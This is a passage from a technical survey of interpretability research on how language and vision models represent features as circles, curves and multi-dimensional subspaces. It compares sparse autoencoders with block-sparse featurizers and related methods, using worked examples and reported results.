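This explains why there is a curve, but not why it bends through more dimensions than it seems to need. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending makes more functions of the value available to a linear readout. For a value z between 0 and 1, if the network stores only z, every linear readout has the form az + b, which can't peak in the middle. If it stores the pair (z, z²), the readout z − z² is 0 at both ends and peaks at 0.25 when z = 0.5. The next layer can then detect middle values, such as the 1940s within the twentieth century, with a single linear step. This benefit is plausible, and both explanations could be right, but the paper doesn't show that the benefit is why training produces curves.

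Modell and colleagues also prove that the length of a path along the manifold is proportional to its length in the original set of values. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between the corresponding directions is a decreasing function g of the squared distance s² between the values. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity g(s²) are √(2 − 2g(s²)) apart. Since g(0) = 1, this is close to √(−2g′(0)) × s when s is small. A path consists of many such small steps, so its total length scales by the same factor, √(−2g′(0)).

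They tested this on the years in GPT-2 Small. The order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the spacing between years did not match the number of years between them. On the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the spacing fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between the distances. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed, so it needs testing on other models.

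An OpenAI text-embedding model represents a whole text as one vector. Its vectors for the dates in a year fitted a circular distance well (correlation 0.97), but the evidence for colours was weaker. These fits required projecting the vectors onto a few principal components, and the discarded components often had structure of their own. Looking at too few dimensions can also mislead, as with the circles of days and months in Mistral, which look fairly regular in two dimensions but bend out of the plane in three.

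### How sparse autoencoders represent a manifold

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model each activation as the sum of one point from each active manifold. They distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In compact capture, a few atoms span a subspace that contains the whole manifold, and the SAE uses the same atoms for every point. In tiling, each atom covers only part of the manifold.

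A two-dimensional subspace can exactly represent every point on a circle of radius one centred on the origin. If instead only one atom may be active for each point, with a nonnegative coefficient, it takes 32 atoms to keep the error within 10% of the point's length, and 315 to keep it within 1%. When the nearest atom is at an angle α from the point, the best coefficient is cos α, which leaves an error of sin α. For a maximum error of 10%, α can be at most 5.74°, so each atom covers an arc of 11.48°, and 360/11.48 ≈ 31.4, which rounds up to 32 atoms.

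For a sphere in three dimensions, each atom at the 10% limit covers about 0.25% of the surface. Covering the whole sphere takes at least 399 atoms, and actually more, because circular patches can't cover a sphere without overlapping. A three-dimensional subspace would again represent the sphere exactly.

Compact capture uses far fewer atoms than tiling, but the L1 penalty discourages it. Four atoms pointing along e1, −e1, e2 and −e2 can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly with nonnegative coefficients, whose L1 norm averages 4/π ≈ 1.27. With 32 evenly spaced atoms, two neighbours can also reconstruct any point exactly, and the L1 norm is never more than 1.005. An SAE with spare atoms can therefore lower its loss by tiling the circle. Engels and colleagues relied on a similar argument when they looked for circles among latents with similar directions.

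Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture happens when the dictionary contains k atoms that span the manifold's subspace, the dictionary meets the coherence condition given earlier for k active atoms, and the reconstruction error is low. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised one and allows negative coefficients, which most SAEs don't allow. With nonnegative coefficients, two perpendicular atoms cover only a quarter of a centred circle, and covering all of it takes at least three atoms. A tiling doesn't meet the coherence condition, because neighbours among the 32 atoms have a cosine of 0.98.

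They tested these ideas on synthetic data made from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. Each activation had 128 entries and combined four manifolds, and the TopK SAEs had 512 latents. Compact capture was best with about four active latents. It got worse with fewer, because unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with more, because several redundant atoms responded to the same point, which the researchers call dilution. The best setting is surprisingly low, since fully capturing four manifolds that span about 2.6 dimensions each would take roughly ten active atoms.

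The tests on real activations covered five SAE designs, each trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 million tokens. An initial check confirmed that the layer contained curved structures for concepts such as temperature, colour and age. Moving an activation gradually between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, also changed the model's output smoothly.

For each manifold, they then picked atoms one at a time and measured how much of the manifold those atoms could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs had not captured it compactly. Most latents covered limited, overlapping regions of the manifold. On the manifold of calendar years, many SAEs had latents for the final digit, active at every tenth year, and others that carried information about the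 decade. This is harder to call a failure, since both are reasonable features.

Tiling may also explain why different SAEs learn different latents. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, the individual latents matched poorly, but each SAE's latents together described almost the same shape for the points of a given manifold. Two SAEs can divide a circle at different places and still represent it equally well, so a poor match between individual latents is weak evidence that one of the SAEs is wrong.

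If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Similar decoder directions are an unreliable guide, because latents on opposite sides of a circle have opposite decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model to estimate how one latent being active changes the chance that another is active, once the rest are taken into account. Two latents with a positive link tend to be active together, as in compact capture, while two with a negative link tend to exclude each other, as when each covers a separate part of a manifold.

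In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three groups clearly, while cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. A simpler measure, the chance that one latent is active given that another is, did about as well, so the test doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing. They see it as a workaround until there are methods that look for manifolds directly.

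### Features coded by size

Circular and curved representations challenge the claim that each feature has one direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where a different claim fails, that the length of a feature's vector represents the feature's strength. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens, chosen from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. A GRU is a network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single vector called the hidden state.

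The smallest networks appeared to store all the positions in the same directions at different scales. In a toy version with a single number, each token is +1 or −1, and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence +, −, + becomes 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. This total is positive, so the first token is +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so the second is −. Adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so the third is +. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because reading it means peeling off one layer at a time.

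No linear readout with a single threshold can recover the second token. With two tokens, the stored number is 1.1 or −0.9 when the second token is +, and 0.9 or −1.1 when it is −. The values for + and − alternate along the number line, so no single cutoff separates them. Additivity still holds because the stored number is a sum, but a token's coefficient now encodes the positions where it occurs. For example, a token in positions 1 and 3 has a coefficient of 1.01, with a digit marking each position.

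To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of replacing a token in the hidden state and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The first replaced the contents of a separate subspace for each position, and the second used a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third subtracted the old token's learned vector and added the new token's, both multiplied by a scale that depended on the position.

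| Successful replacements, by number of entries in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences correctly, so a failure to learn the task doesn't explain why the subspace methods failed on them. The largest networks developed a separate subspace for each position, and the scale method worked on them too, so its success doesn't rule out linear subspaces. In these experiments, coding by magnitude alone appeared only in small networks.

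This result disproves the claim that networks always store features as directions, but it gives little evidence about how often language models store them in other ways. Language models are much wider than the networks that relied on magnitude alone, and they hold many unrelated features at once. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 30 active features, interference alone had a standard deviation of 0.086, which would make a component of magnitude 0.01 hard to read.

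### Features that may not add

Additivity would fail if two features together contributed something that neither contributes alone. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that activations contain an identity code for which features are present and an integration code for how they combine. In one of its examples, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

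Claflin tested this by adding two components to a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents. One was another linear function of the latents. The other used products of pairs of latents, such as c_1 c_2, which contribute only when both latents are active. Claflin trained the whole network on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, using 5 million tokens. The reconstruction error fell by about 41%, from 0.275 for an ordinary SAE to 0.162.

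Most of this improvement doesn't seem to come from the products. Claflin also replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The linear component alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the product component alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding products to the linear component gained only one percentage point. According to the abstract, the small nonlinear component gives a 16.5% improvement on its own, but this figure matches its share of the total improvement (8.6 is about 16.5% of 51.9).

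The linear component isn't evidence against additivity either. In the paper's equations, it takes the same latents as the SAE's decoder, and its output is added to the decoder's. The sum of two linear functions is also linear, so a single ordinary decoder could produce the same output. The gain may come from differences in training.

Claflin also looked for an integration feature that affected the model's behaviour. A second SAE, trained inside the integration component of an earlier version, had 7,500 latents. Claflin selected the one that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion. Changing its value affected the model's scores for formal and emotional words in a way that wasn't the sum of two separate effects (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence from one selected latent. The texts that activated such latents most strongly were uninformative, often only the word "that"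 or a closing bracket.

An additive model can accommodate even a real product term. If "surprise" and "birthday" together add a vector g for joy, a larger dictionary can include g as another atom. Its coefficient would depend nonlinearly on the coefficients of the other two, which the additive model allows. Claflin accepts that some apparent integrations may be ordinary features that a larger SAE would have learned. Products would still be useful if they described many combinations with fewer parameters than separate atoms need, but showing this would require comparing them with larger SAEs.

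### Is one direction a useful approximation?

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form holds that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong form holds that they represent all features this way. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. The circles and onion representations count against only the strong form. In a discussion of the essay, Smith says that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of feature directions would be evidence against the strong form. Smith adds that defining "feature" more loosely could rescue the hypothesis but would also make it harder to test.

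Single directions can still be a reasonable approximation. If a feature has seven values, seven atoms can represent it without error, and a researcher can label them "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. Even a continuous circle needs only 32 atoms for an error of at most 10%, which may be accurate enough for detecting what a text is about. SAEs also helped researchers find many of the known circles and curves, and Modell and colleagues don't think these discoveries make SAEs obsolete.

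The main objection is that a list of labelled atoms leaves out how they are arranged. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone builds a substitute activation space with the same features, active on the same inputs, but places their directions at random. The days of the week would no longer be in order around a circle, so later layers could no longer use that order. Moving two days forward on the circle is the same 103° rotation from any day, but with random directions the network would have to learn a separate change for each day. By the usual account of superposition, though, nothing important would be missing as long as the directions were nearly perpendicular.

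The essay argues that such structure is probably common, and that researchers noticed circles first because they are easy to see in two dimensions. It considers three ways to explain the structure: a separate explanation for each case, a general theory of arrangement added to superposition, or a new theory that replaces superposition. To support the third, it notes that sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and other boats in any space organised by meaning. An SAE might find "blue" and "boat" directions in such a space even if the model doesn't compute with them.

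The later experiments with word lists weaken part of this argument. They produced an ordered circle of months from co-occurrence alone, so superposition with correlated features may be enough to explain the order. But a list of atoms would still omit the order, and the interventions on Mistral and Llama suggest that models use it.

The omission matters most when researchers try to change a feature. Suppose an activation represents Tuesday and they add the Wednesday atom at strength 1. The result points halfway between the two days but lies outside the circle, at 1.8 times its radius. Subtracting the Tuesday atom as well would give exactly Wednesday. But for a value between two days, or one that several overlapping latents represent, they would need to change a group of latents together. If they know the plane, they can rotate the activation to any point on the circle without changing its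 length.

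## Recovering multi-dimensional features that are active together

Suppose a language model keeps the days of the week on a circle in one plane and the months on a circle in another. The activation for "a Tuesday in March" then contains a point from each circle, and only their sum is visible. To recover the two features, we have to work out which planes contribute to the sum and where in each plane the contribution lies. Block-sparse methods do this with the model from the first section:

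x = Σ z_g D_g + noise

The b directions in D_g span the subspace of block g, and z_g holds the activation's b coordinates in that subspace. For any one activation, z_g is zero for most blocks.

### Why the penalty counts blocks

An L1 penalty charges for each coordinate separately, which is why it favours covering a circle with many single atoms over spanning it with a few. Fel and colleagues derive a different penalty from a simple assumption about how activations arise. Each block is on with probability p, independently of the others. When it is on, its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere within a distance R of the origin. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the most probable code is the one that minimises

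½ ‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p)

and V is the volume of a ball of radius R in b dimensions. An active block costs λ wherever its coordinates lie, because the assumed density is the same throughout the ball.

Larger blocks usually carry a larger penalty because V grows with b when R is large enough. For example, suppose σ = 0.1, p = 0.01 and R = 2, and a block doesn't overlap with any others. Switching it on is worthwhile only if it explains a component longer than 0.35 for a block with one direction, 0.38 for two and 0.40 for three.

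The penalty should also depend on each block only through its norm, the length of z_g. Tuesday's coordinates on the circle were (0.62, 0.78), which give an L1 penalty of 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 51°, the same point becomes (1, 0) and the L1 penalty falls to 1, although the activation has not changed. The norm is 1 in both cases. Fel and colleagues point out that any penalty unchanged by such rotations can depend only on the norm.

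### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best code under this penalty is NP-hard, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Each computes all the codes in a single pass, as an SAE does:

| Variant | Encoder | Blocks that stay active | Constraint on the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A learned linear map, separate from the dictionary | The k blocks with the largest norms | A limit on the overall size of each block |
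| Grassmannian | Dot products with the dictionary's own directions, times one learned scale | The k blocks with the largest norms | Directions within a block are perpendicular and have length one |
| Group Lasso | A learned linear map, separate from the dictionary | Blocks whose norm exceeds a learned threshold | None specified |

The first two train on reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term that keeps unused blocks learning. The third adds a penalty on the sum of the block norms. It also subtracts a threshold from the norm of each active block without changing the block's direction. With a threshold of 1, for example, a block with coordinates (3, 4) and norm 5 becomes (2.4, 3.2), with norm 4.

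None of the variants applies a ReLU to individual coordinates, because nonnegative coordinates would confine each block to part of its subspace.

Choosing blocks by their norms in one pass can select an inactive block, just as choosing atoms by their dot products can select an inactive atom. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the plane of e1 and e2, which holds the days, is one block, and e3 ("French") and f4 are each one-dimensional blocks. A French sentence about Tuesday gives the activation (0.62, 0.78, 1). The norms are 1 for the day block, 1 for e3 and 1.39 for f4, so the two blocks with the largest norms include f4, which is inactive.

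Even an exact search over pairs of blocks couldn't identify the true code, because √3 f4 plus the point (−0.38, −0.22) in the day plane gives the same activation. No day lies at that point, which is only 0.44 from the centre of the circle, but the block model allows every point in the plane. Minimizing the sum of the norms would also select the wrong code, because the sum is 2 for the true code and 1.61 for the best code that uses all three blocks.

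Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a version of the coherence guarantee for blocks. A greedy search finds the correct blocks if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 are active, where μ is the largest cosine between any direction in one block's subspace and any direction in another's. The guarantee assumes no noise and a known dictionary whose directions are perpendicular within each block. In the example above, μ is 0.82 because f4 overlaps with the day plane, so the guarantee holds only when one block is active.

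### A test with known shapes

To test recovery, Fel and colleagues generated 128-dimensional activations from 128 features. Half of the features were line segments, and the other half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and disks, each in its own randomly chosen subspace. Each activation was the sum of points from four features, without noise. The features have about 237 dimensions in total, so the test includes superposition, but this total is less than twice the 128 dimensions available.

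For each feature, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. They then measured how much of the feature's contribution that block alone reproduced, using R², where 1 means perfect recovery. For the SAE, they picked the best-fitting atoms, up to the number of dimensions in the feature.

| Method | R² as published | R² after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 | – |
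| The three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE is an autoencoder that Francel designed to find manifolds in language models. Its encoder passes the activation through a linear map and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, then divides the result among several experts. Each expert compresses its share to a short vector, and only the experts whose vectors have the largest norms across a batch stay active. The repaired version removes the leaky ReLU and chooses the experts separately for each activation instead of across a batch.

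The mixture failed because it assigns each activation to one region, while these activations were sums of four features. Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces it had learned, chose the few that best fitted each activation, and estimated their coordinates jointly by least squares. This improved the results greatly, which shows that the mixture had found useful subspaces even though it combined them in the wrong way for this data. The repaired version no longer corresponds to any consistent probability model, and Fel and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

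The comparison shows that block-sparse methods work well when the data fit their assumptions. The data came from the additive model that motivated the methods, and Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings.

### Features split between blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test and got weaker results. They also used 128 features in 128 dimensions with four active at a time, and trained the Grassmannian variant with 256 blocks of three directions. Its average R² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. The SAE may have scored higher in the previous test partly because Fel and colleagues let it combine its best atoms.

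The reason the block method also scored lower is less clear. Jerpelea and Ananthram used one main setting instead of the best from a sweep, and their equations omit the learned scale. But the main problem, that some features split between two blocks, remained when they varied the number of blocks from 128 to 512.

Over ten training runs, each feature needed one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach an R² of 0.8. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori usually fitted in one block. Other shapes split across blocks in some runs, but every feature fitted in one block at least once. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight allowed instead of four, every feature split.

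When two blocks split a feature, they usually covered nearly perpendicular directions of its subspace. This differs from the tiling in SAEs, where each atom covers a different part of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs and found that both blocks began to specialise in the same feature around the third pass through the data. The two blocks' subspaces first became more similar and then moved apart. Once each block captures something the other misses, removing either one would raise the error, so training does not push them to merge. But only four blocks could be active at once, which should have discouraged using two for one feature, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the features split.

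Their remedy is a selection rule called Tournament Top-K:

1. For each activation, go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. Skip a block if its subspace overlaps with that of a block already chosen by more than 0.1 on their measure, and record a win for the chosen block.
3. Otherwise choose the block, and stop after k have been chosen.
4. If the overlap between two rivals ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever they meet.

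The rule starts after about 16 passes through the data because many pairs that overlap early in training later learn different features. Since the two members of an overlapping pair can't be active together, each has to learn the whole feature, so their overlap grows until one replaces the other. On data with correlated features, the rule raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

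This result may not hold for trained networks. The synthetic subspaces were random, so a large overlap between two blocks nearly always meant that they shared a feature. If a network stores related features in overlapping subspaces, as the word-list experiments suggest for "Christmas" and "December", the rule could suppress a real feature.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried to match the block sizes to the features, using a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. With ordinary selection, the larger blocks were selected too often because they tend to have larger norms. When each norm was divided by the square root of the block's size, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often instead. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension and using a JumpReLU version also failed. The correct assignment would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but once a feature had settled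 in a block of the wrong size, training couldn't move it without temporarily raising the loss. However, with equal-sized blocks, a single block sometimes held up to three unrelated line segments.

### Choosing the block size

Reconstruction error can't determine the block size, because larger blocks always reconstruct more. Fel and colleagues instead choose the size that gives the shortest description of an activation, for a fixed amount of allowed error. The description has four parts:

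- which blocks are active
- their coordinates
- whatever the blocks leave unexplained, described just accurately enough to stay within the allowed error
- the dictionary itself, with its cost shared among all the activations

Blocks save the most in the first part. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes log₂ C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions has 3,000 atoms, and naming the 30 active ones takes log₂ C(3000, 30) ≈ 239 bits. Both codes then describe 30 coordinates, so the block code is about 161 bits shorter.

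The saving disappears if the features are one-dimensional. The SAE then needs only 10 of its 3,000 atoms, which take about 94 bits to specify. That is 16 bits more than specifying the blocks, but the SAE has 20 fewer coordinates to describe, so its description is shorter if each of those extra coordinates takes more than about 0.8 bits. A coordinate whose variance is 64 times the allowed error takes ½ log₂ 64 = 3 bits, so blocks that are too large quickly lengthen the description.

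Fel and colleagues set the allowed error by degrading the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and checking when this began to affect performance. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the degraded activations explained less than 80% of the variance. Depth estimation required about 90%.

At the 80% level, the Grassmannian variant had its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. This supports multi-dimensional features, but less strongly than the headline result suggests. The comparisons kept the number of blocks fixed, so larger blocks also meant more directions in total. The vanilla variant did best with blocks of one to three directions, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues also call the minima shallow and trust the general trend more than any exact block size.

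### What blocks find in vision models

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun estimated how many dimensions each feature uses, which the best block size for a whole dictionary doesn't show. They measured the stable rank of each block's coordinates, which is 1 if the coordinates all lie along one direction and b if they vary equally in all b of the block's directions. On DINOv3, the average stable rank over 32,000 concepts levelled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 directions available.

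That figure depends on the measure, because stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By effective rank, another measure in the same paper, blocks with 16 directions used about 10 of them in the vanilla and Grassmannian variants. A block can also have several dimensions because it merged several features, as happened with the line segments. So the results suggest many features in DINOv3 have more than one dimension, but the usual number is uncertain.

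The clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents fill most of the gaps between these neurons, but they also divide the full circle of orientations into separate pieces. A single Grassmannian block with 16 directions responds to curves at every orientation and arranges them in one continuous shape.

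As a curve turns through 360°, the block's contribution follows a closed path. Fel and colleagues split this path into parts that go round once, twice, three times and so on. The first three parts accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second part is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, which may explain why some curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations. In a control, they kept only the first part and replaced the rest with noise of equal strength. The second and third parts then fell to about 0.04% each, so the original second and third parts don't result from noise or the block method.

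This example also shows that choosing one block size for everything is hard. A block of three directions suited DINOv3 on average, but it couldn't hold all three parts here because each needs two dimensions.

To find blocks in DINOv3 that respond to lighting, the researchers rendered 12 objects while moving a virtual sun. The norm of one block followed the measured brightness at every height of the sun, and another block responded to shadows. Both patterns held for all 12 objects. In the image generator SDXL, the researchers set a "pretzel" block to different values taken from real activations, and the model generated pretzels with different shapes. This is evidence that the block affects the image, although it is a selected example.

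Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained block-sparse featurizers on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP. They found blocks for properties such as colour, position and orientation, but report that most features were still split among several blocks. To see the effect of removing a feature, they had to remove quite a few blocks together. They give few details, but their results suggest that splitting isn't limited to synthetic data.

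### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues tested their methods only on vision models and suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit for language. Dalili and Mahdavi tried a similar design on language models, with mixed but encouraging results.

They first prove a lower bound on the number of atoms an SAE needs. Suppose a feature fills a region of a d-dimensional subspace at distance t from the origin, and the SAE may use at most k atoms for each point. If k is smaller than d, keeping the error below ε takes at least

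C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

atoms, where C doesn't depend on ε. The following table shows how quickly the bound grows when the allowed error falls to a tenth:

| Dimensions of the feature (d) | Atoms allowed per point (k) | Increase in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 | 100 times |
| 6 | 1 | 100,000 times |
| 6 | 3 | 10 times |

The first row matches the circle in the previous section, which needed 32 atoms for a 10% error and 315 for 1%. Once k reaches d, d atoms are enough for any accuracy.

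Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations with several features, but only if the SAE has fewer active atoms in total than one feature has dimensions. SAEs often have 50 or more active atoms, so the bound probably doesn't apply directly to most of them. Splitting can still become severe when the SAE can use only a few active atoms. In their synthetic experiments with 16-dimensional features, reducing the number of active atoms from 64 to 32 raised the number of atoms that accounted for most of a feature's reconstruction from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional features, this number stayed near 8.

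A second result extends the earlier argument that an L1 penalty favours extra atoms. Suppose two perpendicular atoms span a feature's plane. With an L1 penalty of λ, shrinkage leaves an error of λ along each atom wherever both are active. A new atom halfway between them would have a dot product of √2 λ with this error. This exceeds the penalty of λ for using the new atom, so adding it lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding an atom in any other direction in the feature's subspace would also lower the average loss. The proof covers the L1 penalty but not TopK.

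Their alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), keeps the groups with the largest norms, much like the vanilla block-sparse featurizer. To handle features of mixed sizes, it also penalises the sum of the singular values of each group's combined encoder and decoder, which encourages the group to use only as many dimensions as necessary. This partly worked on synthetic data. For one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered the effective rank of the matching groups from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the correct value of 1. Groups for eight-dimensional features kept a rank of 7.9.

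The researchers prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, training to the optimum would put the whole feature in one group. They don't prove this for several features active at once, the case that matters for superposition.

An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared SASA with three kinds of SAE. SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active. The SAEs had 24,576 latents with 120 active, matching SASA's total number of directions and the number active.

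| GPT-2 Small | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ability to predict text preserved after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption on the first-letter test | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption for ten families, such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling the members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

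The fourth row is the most relevant to multi-dimensional features. A classifier had to identify, for example, which weekday a text mentioned, using either one SASA group or up to six SAE latents. Either way, the classifier had at most six numbers, so the group did keep related values together. The third row is less conclusive because the test compared a whole group with individual latents. With groups of two directions, SASA's absorption for families rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's. Much of its advantage on this measure therefore depends on having large groups.

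Large groups may also explain why SASA did worse in the last row. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its subspace. This could be one broad feature for time, or several features that the group merged. Either way, the group is hard to capture in a short description.

In Mistral-7B, the months formed a complete ring in one group. When the researchers removed the part of the activation in the subspace of a group selected for month names, the model's total probability for month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing other subspaces left it at 84.7% or higher. The selected subspace is therefore important for predicting months, but the model can still predict them quite often without it.

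### Dividing the whole space

Block-sparse methods look for many subspaces, which may overlap, and use a few at a time. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) instead divide the entire activation space into perpendicular subspaces. They assume that features come in groups of alternatives. For example, the previous word may be "the" or "under" but not both, while the topic of the text can vary separately. Alternatives never occur together, so they can share a subspace with little interference, while separate groups get perpendicular subspaces.

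For example, suppose e1 and e2 are alternatives, and e3 varies independently of them. If we divide the space into the plane of e1 and e2 and the line of e3, the activations' projections onto the plane lie along just two lines. If we instead pair e1 with e3, the projections fill part of a plane, so each is usually further from its nearest neighbour. Huang and Hahn's method looks for the division that makes these distances small:

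1. Rotate the activations and divide their entries into small groups of equal size, each of which is a subspace.
2. Within each subspace, find the nearest neighbour of every activation's projection.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, and repeat.
4. From time to time, merge two subspaces if their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is above a threshold.

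Small distances roughly correspond to low entropy, meaning less spread-out data. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the sum of the subspaces' entropies makes the subspaces less dependent on each other. In this respect the method resembles ICA, but it uses subspaces instead of single directions.

In a synthetic test with 40 features, split into two groups of alternatives, in 12 dimensions, the method separated the groups almost perfectly. It couldn't separate the features in the four-feature example, though. Because f4 overlaps with e1, e2 and e3, all four would have to stay in the same subspace.

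Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 Small using five pieces of information, such as the previous word, whose location in the model earlier research had studied. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another text and measured how strongly the effects were concentrated in a few subspaces. A score of 0 means all subspaces had equal effects, and a score close to 1 means one subspace had nearly all of the effect. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE features and 0.21 for random ones. However, they chose the method's settings using these same tests. The SAE clusters also did better on two of the five tests before adjusting for the size or variance of the subspaces.

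For the word "a" in one text, four subspaces of the same layer represented the word itself, the word before it, its position and the topic. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, one subspace mainly affected answers recalled from training and another mainly affected answers copied from the prompt.

These subspaces are much larger than the blocks in the previous experiments. The method started with at least 32 dimensions per subspace, which allows at most 24 subspaces in GPT-2 Small. The two subspaces in Qwen had 256 and 64 dimensions. Each subspace is more like a variable that can take many values than a single feature. A researcher could divide the space this way and then look for a sparse dictionary inside each subspace, if perpendicular subspaces are a good approximation.

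### Grouping latents after training

Researchers can also train an ordinary SAE and then group its latents by their directions or by when they are active.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) applied the first approach to an SAE with 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma-2-9B. It used k-subspace clustering on the decoder directions instead of activations. K-subspace clustering avoids the problem with cosine similarity described earlier, because latents on opposite sides of a circle still lie in the same plane.

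Small transformers trained on sequences with a few hidden states can represent uncertainty about the current state as a point in a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Levinson used the method to look for these multi-dimensional features in a small transformer that had five of them, and found all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

In Gemma, the method produced 13 clusters that passed the initial checks, most of them triangles. Random groupings of the latents produced only three. A triangle can also appear when each latent covers a different part of a feature, so Levinson tested whether the position in the triangle predicted the model's next word better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 clusters passed this test for activations near the corners, in the interior or both. None of the three random clusters passed according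 to the reported figures, although one did according to a table caption.

This shows that the latents in those five clusters carry more information together than any one of them alone. It doesn't show that the triangle is the right description, since a simple combination of several latents might predict the next word equally well. Steering gave little further support, since only one cluster, which seemed to represent grammatical person, both passed the prediction test and scored higher on steering than all the random clusters.

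Grouping latents by when they are active depends on other assumptions. In their synthetic test, Jerpelea and Ananthram grouped the SAE's latents by activity in two ways. One was partial correlation, which measures how two latents vary together after accounting for the others.

| Average R² | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by a method called ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
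| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When features were independent, grouping the SAE's atoms recovered more than half of the block method's advantage without retraining the SAE. ValuePCA lost almost all of its gain when features were correlated, while partial correlation lost less. Atoms that represent the same plane tend to be active together, but so do atoms for separate features that often occur together, so grouping can merge those features.

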